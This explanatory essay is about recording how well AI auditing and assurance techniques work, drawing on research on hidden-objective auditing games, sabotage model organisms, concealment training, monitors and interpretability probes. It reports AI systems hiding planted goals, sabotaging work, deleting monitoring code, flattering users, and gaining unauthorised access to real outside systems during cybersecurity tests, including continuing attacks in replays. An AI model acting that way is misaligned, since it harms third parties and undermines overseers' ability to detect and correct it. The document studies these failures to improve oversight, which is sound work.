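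Gohar and colleagues complain that several defeaters in the literature amount to "Unless it doesn't work". Their card makes it harder to be that vague by requiring the writer to describe the trigger and the component. It also has a place for reviewers' reasons for dismissing a challenge, so the next team does not have to repeat the argument. They have not yet run a user study, and their case studies show that people can complete the cards, but not that the cards improve safety.

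Unlike a case record, a defeater card can describe something that has never happened. The two would work well together because recorded failures can serve as defeaters. For example, if a library records that an audit missed three in ten planted flaws, anyone who argues that a model is fair because the same audit found nothing would have to address that miss rate.

### A full record: sparse autoencoders and harmful intent

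On 26 March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind published *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, which compared two ways of using a language model's internal activity to detect when a user wants help with something harmful.

As a language model processes text, each of its layers produces long lists of numbers called activations. A linear probe multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give a score. Researchers set the weights using examples they have labelled harmful or harmless. The method is simple and needs little computation, but it detects only what the labels cover.

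A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network, trained without labels, that translates a model's activations into a large set of features called latents and then reconstructs the activations from them. Only a few latents are active at a time. Researchers hope that each latent will match a concept people can recognise, such as violence or a question mark. They can then build a "sparse probe" from one or a few latents.

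Smith and colleagues expected sparse probes to do better on unfamiliar prompts. A linear probe can use every number in the activations, so it might learn accidental patterns in its training examples. A probe with only a few meaningful latents seemed more likely to capture the harmful intent itself.

To test this, they trained the probes on harmful requests from one dataset and harmless ones from another. They also disguised some harmful prompts and made others innocuous by adding instructions, such as a request only to count the words in the text. The final test used different datasets and alterations.

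| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Claim tested** | On unfamiliar prompts, a sparse probe detects harmful intent better than a linear probe, or nearly as well |
| **System and version** | Gemma 2 9B, the version tuned to follow instructions; layer 20 |
| **Technique, version and settings** | Google DeepMind's GemmaScope SAEs, as released and after further training on chat data; probes with 1 to 50 latents |
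| **Access and effort** | Full access to the model's activations; cost and staff time not stated |
| **Comparison method** | A linear probe on activations from the same model |
| **Source of ground truth** | The harmful or harmless label of each source dataset, changed where an added instruction made a prompt innocuous |
| **Result with its denominator** | On 3,850 unfamiliar prompts, the linear probe scored 0.999 and the sparse probes scored lower; training used 4,046 prompts and validation 1,014 |
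| **Who ran it and who paid** | Google DeepMind staff, testing their employer's model and SAEs |
| **What somebody decided** | The team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority but kept SAEs as a tool |
| **Date for review** | None set; reopen for a better SAE design or a different task |

The score is the AUROC, which is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen harmful prompt above a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect probe scores 1 and guesswork scores 0.5. (The AUROC does not give the number of misses and false alarms, which depends on where a user sets the threshold for raising an alert.)

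Probes with a single latent could not fit the training examples. Probes with about 20 latents fit them and also handled new prompts of the familiar kind, but did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap to the linear probe.

Another experiment suggests that part of the reason is that the SAEs discarded information that mattered most when the prompts changed. The team trained linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. On new prompts of the familiar kind, these probes scored at most 0.0024 below probes trained on the original activations. On unfamiliar prompts, they scored 0.048 lower with the released SAEs and 0.039 lower after further training.

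Without the linear probe for comparison, someone who tested only familiar prompts could have recorded the 20-latent probe as a success. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) had the same problem when they tested SAE probes on a wide range of datasets. They recall in *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* that they were "initially tricked by promising results", but the improvements disappeared when they tried hard to find a strong alternative.

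Their result usefully agrees with Google DeepMind's, but the two are only partly independent because Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both projects. The agreement still belongs in the record because Smith and colleagues say their own results would not have been enough to change the team's direction.

### The case for keeping sparse autoencoders

The main reply to this result is that the test did not cover what SAEs may do best. A linear probe needs labelled examples, so somebody must already know what to look for. An SAE learns without labels, and its latents might reveal a concept that nobody had thought to label.

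While inspecting an early version of the experiment's data, the team noticed that a latent for question marks separated harmful prompts from harmless ones very well, because only the harmless dataset contained questions. A probe could have scored well by detecting question marks, so the team cleaned the data before the main comparison. The linear probe's near-perfect score therefore depends partly on the method it beat, which exposed the flaw in the data.

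The example is weaker than it first appears because it revealed a flaw in the data, not an unknown concept inside a model. Kantamneni and colleagues also found flaws of this kind with simpler methods, such as reading the texts that a linear probe scored highest. They do not rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks.

The wider evidence for SAEs was thin at the time. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* lists several promising applications, but each came from a detailed study of a single example, and the comparisons varied in rigour. In 2026 researchers were still asking whether SAEs do better than random baselines (*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026). That paper identifies the lack of ground truth as a critical problem, since nobody has a list of a model's true features to check the latents against. The record should therefore list the discovery of unknown concepts as untested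 by this experiment.

A one-line entry reading "sparse autoencoders failed" would leave out all of this. Someone hoping to explore a model for unexpected behaviour might drop SAEs because of a test on a different task, and a reader with a newer SAE would not know that the result came from particular SAEs on one layer of one model. The entry would also omit that a linear probe, which takes little compute, worked almost perfectly. A library should also file the experiment under linear probes, as a success.

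### A short core and optional fields

Readers want more detail than contributors want to write. The students in Madrid said they would use the catalogue but not fill it in. They disliked its blank fields but also thought it contained too much information. Auditors may be even more reluctant to contribute, since they have less time than students. Staufer and colleagues acknowledge that an audit card means extra work for people who are often already short of resources, especially in small organisations.

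Contributors should have to complete seven of the ten fields: the claim, the system, the technique, the comparison method, the ground truth, the result, and who ran and paid for the test. Leaving out any of these could seriously mislead a reader. For example, the 20-latent probe would look good without the comparison, and one failure would look like a failure of SAEs in general if the claim were missing.

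Contributors may answer "none", "not known" or "confidential", but they should not leave a field blank, because a reader cannot tell which of the three a blank means. For confidential details, the library could copy STREAM's arrangement, in which the developer shows the sensitive material to an independent third party and publishes that party's statement.

The other three fields don't need to be filled in right away. Access and effort can be optional, with a prompt for one line. Contributors often can't know what decisions a test will lead to on the day it ends, so the library's staff should ask a few months later and set the review date then. As in the experience factory, this gives the work to people who aren't rushing to finish the project. The record could add optional questions for each technique, such as STREAM's questions on grading for a benchmark, or a question about the auditors'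 expertise for red-teaming.

A shorter form will not guarantee that anyone learns from the records. *Software Experience Bases*, which includes a study of four such collections in Norway in the late 1990s, identifies absorbing written experience as the main difficulty, ahead of writing it down. That is another reason to keep the core brief enough to read in a minute or two. The choice of seven fields is a judgement. A new library could test it by giving half its contributors the core form and half the full one, then counting how many of each come back complete.

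## Testing whether a technique works

Ground truth is the hardest core field to fill in, because someone has to know independently whether the technique gave the right answer. If an audit finds no problems, a second audit of the same kind cannot confirm that result, since it would have the same blind spots.

The most direct way to test a technique is to plant a flaw in a system and see whether the technique finds it. Testers can also scramble the model and check that the technique's findings change, or run a method that needs fewer resources on the same systems to see how much the technique adds. Harm after deployment can also reveal a flaw, but by then the flaw has already affected people.

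### A planted goal and four teams

In an auditing game, one group trains a model with a flaw and other groups try to find it without being told what it is. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic, describes such a game. The researchers trained a language model to seek high scores from its reward model, the program that rates its answers during training, whether or not the answers were good. They also trained it to conceal this goal.

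*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the hidden goal. The teams used several techniques, and *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) credits the discovery partly to sparse autoencoders, whose active features revealed the goal. Google DeepMind's experiment had not tested sparse autoencoders on this kind of open-ended search.

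The score of three out of four measures how the teams performed and is weak evidence of how well any one technique works. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* explains that such games rarely produce better statistics because auditors vary in skill, recruiting enough experts is close to impossible, and nobody can replay a game once they know the answer.

Anthropic therefore gave the same challenge to an AI agent, which can start over as often as researchers like. In one run, the agent used interpretability tools to guess that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning the model. A single agent found the hidden goal in only 13% of attempts. One weakness was that it tended to stick with an early idea. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and pooled their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Interpretability tools and a tool for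 searching the training data were key to success.

These rates are probably somewhat inflated, because Anthropic used the same game to develop the agent and to test it. The agents also lost track of long investigations in ways that people would not, so a tool that helps an agent may not help a human auditor as much.

### Adding sound models to the test

A game with one flawed model can reveal misses but not false alarms, because there is no sound model to accuse wrongly. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and added two benign versions. One benign version had also received extra training, on documents based on the principles Anthropic sets for Claude. Without this version, an auditor might have identified the flawed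 models just by noticing that they had been retrained.

An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions. A human auditor, who did not know which models were saboteurs, then had two hours to study the results. He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32.

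Working alone, the automated agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual conversations, but lost that evidence when it condensed thousands of conversations into one report and a set of average scores. The human found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the worst scores. A case library should therefore record two results, one for the agent alone and one for the agent with a human reader.

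The choice of benign models also affected the outcome. Both misbehaved more than the Claude model that Anthropic was selling at the time. Treutlein and colleagues write that if the benign models had behaved as well as that one, the average scores alone would have been enough to identify all three saboteurs. However, the saboteurs were not trained to hide what they did, so the test provides little evidence about a model whose sabotage looks like honest mistakes.

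### AuditBench

Sheshadri and colleagues built AuditBench to compare auditing tools over many planted flaws instead of one. They chose 14 behaviours, including flattery, inventing citations, and a quiet preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model on example conversations that displayed it or on documents that described it.

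Many of the resulting models disclosed their behaviour when asked, which would have made the test too easy. Sheshadri and colleagues report that the document-trained models did so on about 51% of test prompts. The team therefore trained every model not to disclose its behaviour, using one of two methods. The weaker method trained models to imitate answers that revealed nothing, and the stronger one also penalised revealing answers. With 14 behaviours, each planted in two ways and concealed in two ways, there were 56 models.

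An AI agent then investigated each model. It could always chat with the model, and in most set-ups it had one other tool. At the end it submitted ten guesses, and another AI model judged whether any of them matched the planted behaviour. With 16 attempts per model, each of the 13 set-ups required 896 investigations. That is too many for a human team and would be expensive even with an AI agent, so the designers refined their tools on quicker tests without the agent.

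| What the agent had in addition to chat | Investigations that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with the agent writing the prompts | About 35% |
| Text completion, with a second AI model writing the prompts | 58.0% |
| Summaries from an automated red-teaming tool, Petri | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Text completion means giving the model the start of a document to continue, outside the usual chat format. The continuation may contain things the model would not reveal as an assistant. The technique worked, but only when a second model did the tedious work of writing varied prompts, up to 100 at a time. On its own, the agent never used text completion in two-thirds of the investigations where it was available.

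Honesty steering is the clearest case of a technique that looked useful when tested alone but then made the agent less effective. It adds a pattern, taken from the contrast between honest and deceptive answers, to the model's activations. The designers chose its strength by testing it on 12 of the models, without the agent, and measuring how much evidence of the planted behaviour the output contained. But the steered models also produced false admissions of faults, and the agent spent its time on those and did worse than it would have with chat alone.

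Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". Even good evidence did not always help the agents. One model had learned to become increasingly enthusiastic during a conversation. Petri's summaries described exactly that, but the agents mistook it for flattery and reported the wrong behaviour.

Sparse autoencoders provided little benefit overall, although they helped a great deal with one document-trained model that was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent identified that model's behaviour in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone and in 8 with the autoencoder. But it succeeded in 15 with each of two tools that needed no access to the model's internals.

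AuditBench measures false alarms poorly. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, and an agent could make nine wrong guesses without penalty as long as the tenth was right. Some guesses counted as wrong may have been correct, because planting a flaw supplies ground truth only about that flaw, and Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove oddities that the original model already had.

### Scrambling the model

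A test that takes less work is to run the technique on a system in which it should no longer find what it found before. The classic example is saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a model's decision. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) points out that an edge detector can produce a map that looks just as coherent but has nothing to do with the model's decision. A map that outlines the bird in a photograph the model labeled "bird" can therefore look convincing without explaining the label.

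Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, proposed a way to tell the difference. Everything a model has learned is in its weights, so if somebody replaces the weights with random numbers, an explanation of the model ought to change. They illustrate this with a model that multiplies two inputs by weights and adds the results:

f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

One standard way to explain this model is to give its two weights, because each weight measures how much a small change in its input affects the output. With weights of 3 and 1, the first input matters three times as much as the second, while with random weights of 0.5 and 2, the second matters four times as much as the first. A method that gave the same explanation for both sets of weights could not be describing the model.

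For a real network, the tester randomises the layers cumulatively, starting from the output, or randomises each layer on its own. At each step they compare the new map with the original, often by ranking the pixels in each by importance and calculating how well the rankings agree. In a second version, they train a new model on the same images with the labels shuffled. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024), a review, reports that Adebayo and colleagues found the maps from two popular methods, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, to be independent of both the weights and the training data.

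Later work made the verdict less clear. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) compared eight methods and found that all those that leave the model's gradients unmodified responded to scrambling. A gradient measures how much the output changes with each input. The paper also found that results can depend on how the tester randomises the weights.

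*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the outcome depends on the images. Its experiments used images that contained more than one object, only one of which determined the correct label, so a good map would highlight that object. Guided backpropagation passed this version of the check. A likely reason is that, when a photograph contains a single object, the maps for a trained model and a scrambled one may both outline it because there is little else to outline. A library entry that recorded only "failed the randomisation check" would have made the method look worse than it is.

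Researchers still use the check. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* applied it to a new image model in 2025, and the 2026 comparison of sparse autoencoders with random baselines follows similar reasoning. The check is easy to run because it requires no planted flaw or outside auditors. But passing is only weak evidence that a method works. A method that drew random speckles would pass easily, since no two of its maps would match.

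The recruitment company could run a similar test by shuffling the postcodes among its applicants and repeating the audit. Shuffling would remove any real link between area and success, so if the auditor still flagged many areas, those flags would be due to chance. That could easily happen with the four-fifths rule if some areas had only ten applicants.

### What the technique adds

Even a technique with known error rates may not be worth using. Suppose an auditor examines 100 systems, 20 of which are flawed. The auditor finds 75% of the flaws and raises a false alarm on 10% of the sound systems.

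| | Flawed | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| **Cleared** | 5 | 72 | 77 |
| **Total** | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Before the audit, each system has a 20% chance of being flawed. Among the 23 that the auditor flags, 15 are flawed, or about 65%. Among the 77 cleared systems, 5 are flawed, so a clean result lowers the chance of a flaw from 20% to about 6.5%. The general formula for a cleared system is

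chance of a flaw = p(1 − s) ÷ [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

where p is the share of systems that are flawed, s is the share of flaws that the technique finds and f is the share of sound systems that it flags. Here that is 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 0.72), or 0.065.

The natural baseline is no technique at all. Flagging 23 systems at random would catch between four and five of the flawed ones on average, and the cleared systems would still have a 20% chance of a flaw. The audit is clearly better. But suppose a free toolkit finds 60% of the flaws and raises false alarms on 5% of sound systems. It catches 12 flawed systems, wrongly flags 4, and clears 84, of which 8 are flawed (9.5%). By paying for the audit instead, the company would find three more flaws per hundred systems but also get four more false alarms.

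The share of flags that are correct depends heavily on how common the flaw is. If only 2 systems in 100 were flawed, the same audit would on average find 1.5 of them and raise 9.8 false alarms, so only about 13% of its flags would be right. Flawed systems tend to be far more common in tests with planted flaws than in ordinary use. In the imaginary test of 20 copies of the sifting model, seven of the auditor's eight flags were correct, but if 20 systems in 100 were flawed, only about 64% of flags would be correct at the same error rates. Records should give the rates of misses and false alarms separately, so that readers can apply them to their own systems.

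Comparing a technique with a rival method requires at least one more round of testing, and the comparison can mislead if the testers put less effort into the rival or give it less access. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tried to avoid this. They studied 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned (trained further) for various purposes, such as teaching them false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of text unrelated to the fine-tuning and calculated the average difference in activations over the first five tokens, which are words or parts of words. They then translated this difference into words. For a model taught the false facts about cakes, the words were about cooking.

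An AI agent with this information and up to five questions to the models identified the broad subject of the training in 91% of cases. The best agent without it did so in 39%, although it could ask 50 questions and saw the models' ordinary answers to 20 standard prompts. Minder and colleagues took this result mainly as a warning about the test models, even though it seems to show that having the information works far better than questioning the models without it.

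### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Minder and colleagues concluded that the flaws were too easy to detect. In narrow training, every example concerns the same subject, so the model can do well by keeping that subject slightly active even on unrelated text. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left few traces or none. When they diluted the training data with an equal amount of unrelated text, no agent's average grade exceeded 2 out of 5. But some of the models also learned the false facts less well, so the agents may have had less to find.

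The training data can also leave more obvious clues. *Believe It or Not* (2025) used documents to implant false beliefs, and found that a simple question about surprising beliefs could expose them. It recommends that the documents not describe the facts as surprising. An auditor who used that question in a game would do well without having found a method that works elsewhere.

Szablewski and colleagues provide the most controlled evidence that how a quirk is planted affects its detection. They planted three harmless quirks, such as favouring Italian food, in small language models, using seven methods for each. They adjusted the training so that each version displayed its quirk about equally often, so differences in detection were unlikely to come from differences in quirk strength. Detection still varied widely between versions.

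The most realistic method worked the quirk into the data for the model's original training instead of adding it afterwards. The resulting models were the hardest or second hardest to read with two of the main tools. Quirks were also hard to find in "student" models, which had learned them from another model's answers. Activation oracles, which are language models trained to describe another model's activations in words, identified the quirk in 41.1% of tests on directly trained models and 16.3% of tests on students.

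Unlike Minder and colleagues, they found that dilution did not reliably make a quirk harder to find. In eight comparisons using activation oracles, dilution substantially lowered detection in two, substantially raised it in two, and made no real difference in four. Their models had only about a billion parameters and their quirks were benign, so neither result necessarily holds for a large model with a dangerous flaw.

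There is also evidence that planting a flaw can make a technique look worse than it is. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) argue in *How to train your model organism* that researchers often damage a model while planting the flaw. (A "model organism" is a model with a planted behaviour.) One set of models learned hidden rules for deciding whether to buy a car, through training that rewarded a bare "yes" or "no". When an auditor asked one of these models to explain its decision, it gave no reasons. A version retrained by a gentler method could still hold a conversation, which gave the auditor more information.

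Wang and colleagues retrained 80 such models and tried nine interpretability tools on the original and retrained versions. The logit lens, which translates a model's intermediate activations into words, improved most on the models whose general abilities had recovered most. This is only a correlation, and the logit lens is the tool for which they report a clear link, but it counts against treating every planted flaw as easy.

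They found the same pattern in 19 models from Szablewski and colleagues' collection: the logit lens worked better on models that had stayed close to the original. This can be reconciled with the finding that more realistic training hides a quirk if a flaw that developers introduce during ordinary training is hard to find, and damage to the model makes it even harder to find. Together, the two findings mean that nobody can correct for planting a flaw by subtracting a fixed amount from the score.

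Methods tested on planted flaws have also found natural ones, which is the best reply to the objection. Anthropic reports that its red-teaming agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours and then found unplanted ones in Claude 4, such as conversations drifting into a "spiritual bliss" state. This shows that the skill carries over to some extent, but nobody knows how many natural behaviours the agent missed, so its miss rate on them can't be calculated.

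Planted flaws are therefore more useful for exposing a weak technique than for predicting how often a good one will succeed. Rankings of techniques can also depend on which models are tested. On document-trained models in AuditBench, interpretability tools helped the agent on average when the concealment training was weaker, but made its performance slightly worse when that training was stronger. On models trained on example conversations with the stronger concealment training, no tool beat chat alone by more than 2.1 percentage points. Someone who tested only on the easiest models would have recommended several tools that fail on the hardest.

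The recruitment company can avoid some of these problems because its model is small. It could plant the preference for one area by altering some of the original training data and retraining from the start, which is impractical for most large models. It should retrain the ten sound copies in the same way on the unaltered data, and check that all 20 still sift ordinary applicants equally well. It should also vary the strength of the preference, since an audit that catches a gap of 30 percentage points may miss a gap of five.

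For a large model, Wang and colleagues suggest blending the weights of the flawed model with those of the original:

blended weights = (1 − q) × original + q × flawed

The flaw is at full strength when q is 1 and absent when q is 0. Testers look for a value in between that keeps the behaviour but repairs most of the damage. The "source of ground truth" field should state the method used and the strength of the flaw, because "planted by the developers" could describe an easy test or a hard one.

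## Turning a failure in use into a record

When a system fails in use, the failure supplies some of the ground truth that planted flaws supply in a test. The flaw was there, so any check that passed the system either missed it or never looked for it. An incident database would file the case under the system and the harm. To make it useful to someone choosing a technique, an investigator has to work back from the harm to the checks, in five steps:

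1. List the checks that people relied on when they released the system, including informal ones.
2. Write down what each check reported before release, using documents from the time.
3. Establish what happened and why.
4. Ask whether each check could have caught the problem and, if possible, run it again to find out.
5. Assign the fault, check by check.

The first two steps come before the search for causes because an investigator who already knows the cause tends to list only the checks that seem relevant to it.

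The fault can lie with the technique, the way somebody applied it, a missing check, or a decision to override a warning. Suppose a bias audit clears the recruitment company's model, and six months later the company notices that the model rejects nearly everyone who has taken a career break.

| What the investigator finds | Fault | Entry in the library |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor tested for career breaks, followed the method and saw no difference | Technique | A miss |
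| The method covers career breaks, but the auditor's sample contained hardly any | Application | A miss, filed with the mistake that caused it |
| Nobody tested for career breaks | Missing check | A gap in coverage, with no mark against the audit |
| The auditor reported the difference and the company went ahead | Overridden warning | A hit for the audit |

The distinction between a faulty technique and faulty application is the easiest to abuse, since the seller of a technique can nearly always say that the customer used it wrongly. A workable rule is to attribute the failure to the technique if a competent person following the instructions, with the usual time and access, would have made the same mistake. Mistakes in application still count against a technique's effectiveness in practice, though not against its efficacy under ideal conditions.

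The third step also affects the choice of remedy. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes a company that catches its model deleting code meant to monitor it. If the model was confused, a simple filter that holds destructive actions for a user's approval should be enough. If the model was deliberately subverting oversight, it would work around the filter, so the company would need something stronger and more expensive.

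### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April, recognised the problem by Sunday, and began restoring the previous version on Monday. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks in enough detail to apply the steps to this case.

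| Check | Report before release | Could it have caught the sycophancy? | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations on fixed sets of questions | "Generally looked good" | No, because none of them tracked sycophancy | Missing check |
| Safety evaluations | No result given in OpenAI's account | Probably not, because the ones that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users | Missing check |
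| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version | The users seemed to like it | Probably not, because people may like flattery | Technique |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that the behaviour was slightly off | Perhaps, if somebody had followed up their doubts | Overridden warning |

OpenAI could have run the missing check. It already had researchers working on related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the model, but their work was not part of the release process.

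The A/B test probably had the same blind spot as the training. The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. The A/B test also used this kind of rating, and a model that has learned to win approval will tend to do well on a test of approval. The library entry should therefore be narrow and record that a test of short-term approval did not reveal a flaw that users enjoy. The same test might work well for flaws that annoy people, such as slow or rambling answers.

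The experts' misgivings are harder to classify. OpenAI considered holding the update back because of them but released it because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The software developer Willison (2025) concludes on his blog that the biggest mistake was to give the automated evaluations and A/B tests more weight than the testers' judgment. But the testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style, so an entry saying that expert testing detected the sycophancy would overstate what they found.

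It also matters how often testers feel uneasy about an update that turns out to be fine. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in the year before, and its account does not give the testers' opinion of each one. If they had found every update slightly off, OpenAI could have learned very little from their unease about this one.

OpenAI has since committed to blocking releases over behaviour problems, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. A follow-up entry should record how many releases this commitment has stopped and how many of those releases proved sound.

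### Hindsight and the log

OpenAI wrote that, looking back, its testers' assessments "were hinting at something important". That may be true, but people are bad at judging what they could have known. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff asked people to estimate how likely various endings to a historical conflict had been. Those told of a particular ending rated it as more likely than people who did not know the outcome did, and they were largely unaware that this knowledge had influenced them. In a related study, Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked people to forecast the results of President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union. Afterwards, people tended to remember giving higher odds than they had to events they believed had happened.

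In a post-mortem, hindsight can make a vague doubt look like a clear warning, so too many failures are recorded as cases where someone overrode a warning. It can also make an omitted check seem obvious, when before the release it was one of many that somebody might have run. Both errors understate the techniques' role in the failure by shifting blame to the people who made the decisions.

The best protection against hindsight is a log the team writes before anyone knows the outcome. For each check, it should give the result, what the check was meant to detect, what result would have stopped the release, and any doubts in the tester's own words. It should also say who approved the release and why. Entries need dates, and people should add corrections below them and leave the original text unchanged. A log of the GPT-4o tests would show whether an uneasy tester had written "agrees with everything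 I say" or "too chatty".

A log is less useful when nobody ran the check. To judge whether the omission was reasonable, an investigator could mix the release file with files from releases that went well, then ask reviewers who do not know what happened which releases they would have stopped. If they would have stopped the bad release no more often than the others, the need for the check was probably clear only in hindsight.

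### The Epic sepsis model

The next case shows how a developer's validation can give a favourable result without anyone breaking a rule. Epic Systems, an American maker of hospital records software, supplied hospitals with a model that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The technique examined here is the validation, the test of the model against past patients' records.

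Epic's own documents reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. The sparse-probe experiment used the same measure, on which guessing scores 0.5. Wong and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre and obtained 0.63 (*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, 2021).

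Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. At the alert threshold that Wong and colleagues used, the model missed sepsis in 1,709 of them, or 67%. It raised alerts in 6,971 stays, of which only 843 involved sepsis, so about 88% of the alerts were false alarms. Doctors who receive that many false alarms may stop paying attention to correct alerts.

Whether the developer's validation could have caught this depends on what counted as a correct prediction. A sepsis alert is useful only if it arrives before doctors have recognised the illness. In October 2022 the health news site STAT reported that Epic was overhauling the model, adopting a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and making the model rely less on antibiotic orders. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model that uses those orders can score well in validation by following the doctors'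 judgement.

This is partly a fault in how validation was applied, because validation on past records can use a stricter definition and give no credit for late alerts. It is also a missing check, since many hospitals had adopted the model before anyone had published an independent validation, and a hospital could have run it silently on its own patients first.

Epic objected that the study had not allowed for the tuning that hospitals are supposed to do before using the model. The objection is partly fair, and one medical centre cannot represent all hospitals. But if hospitals commonly use the model without tuning it, buyers need the untuned result. According to STAT, Epic revised its guidance to recommend that hospitals train the model on their own data before clinical use. That change should prompt a new record, because the 2021 figures are for the earlier version.

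### The Nimrod safety case

A safety case is an assurance case about safety, and defeater cards are meant to challenge this kind of argument. Burr and Leslie (2021), in *Ethical Assurance*, argue that one benefit of assurance cases is that people inside and outside the organisation can examine the argument and expose gaps in it.

There was no such benefit for the Nimrod, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft. On 2 September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that fuel had probably touched a hot air duct.

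The Ministry of Defence had relied on a safety case, which was supposed to show that the aircraft was acceptably safe, and on a review of it by QinetiQ, a defence technology company acting as independent adviser. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, had prepared the safety case only a few years earlier. Some 30 years of flying had also reassured people. Haddon-Cave found that BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards "open" and another 30% "unclassified", and that QinetiQ had supported the work without properly checking it.

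Haddon-Cave concluded that careful preparation of the safety case would have revealed the fire risk and prevented the loss. But an investigator who knows which hazard caused a fire can easily overestimate how much it stood out from the rest. The unfinished entries are better evidence that the problem could have been caught, because they were in the file before the crash and anyone could have counted them.

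The fault therefore lay mainly in how the technique was applied. Haddon-Cave wanted safety cases to be shorter, easier to understand, less of a paperwork exercise and renamed "risk cases", but he did not recommend abandoning them. He thought many military safety cases had the same problems as the Nimrod's. If competent organisations keep producing long documents that nobody examines, the technique is partly at fault for making that easy. A library could test this by recording whether someone other than the authors checked the evidence behind each safety case, then comparing the outcomes of cases that were checked this way with those that were not.

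### Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations

In the fourth case, the failure occurred during testing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic was measuring how well the models could attack computer systems, in environments supplied by a partner firm, Irregular. The instructions described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the models could reach the internet. They treated real systems as part of the exercise.

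In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026), Anthropic acknowledges that it had largely relied on one layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Neither company knew that the configuration was wrong. Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but generally reviewed only a sample of the transcripts afterwards.

Anthropic found the incidents because of another company's failure. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 of its own test runs, and within a day it had found three incidents involving six runs. It managed to reach two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman, argues in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's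 answers suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents.

The July search also missed a fourth incident, from January, which went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on 9 September, reports that the incident was in a set of transcripts the search had overlooked.

For the fourth step, Anthropic could run the checks again on the original events, which is rarely possible after an air crash. It found that the safeguards on a publicly available model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the three main incidents. Anthropic had switched off such safeguards for the evaluations to measure the models' full abilities. A safeguard from its coding product would have blocked two of the three. New monitors that act during a run caught the behaviour reliably, but new monitors that read the models'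 reasoning afterwards missed one incident because they accepted the model's mistaken account of its situation. The results for the existing safeguards are more informative, because Anthropic designed the new monitors with these incidents in mind.

Investigators can also replay the model from partway through an incident. In July, Anthropic had noted with cautious optimism that the most recent of the three models stopped once it realised its target was real. In most replays, that model carried on, so Anthropic now thinks the good outcome may have been luck. Investigators can also use replays to compare models. Kumari, in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, describes replays of a separate incident. Mythos 5 began the same attack in 83% of them, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models.

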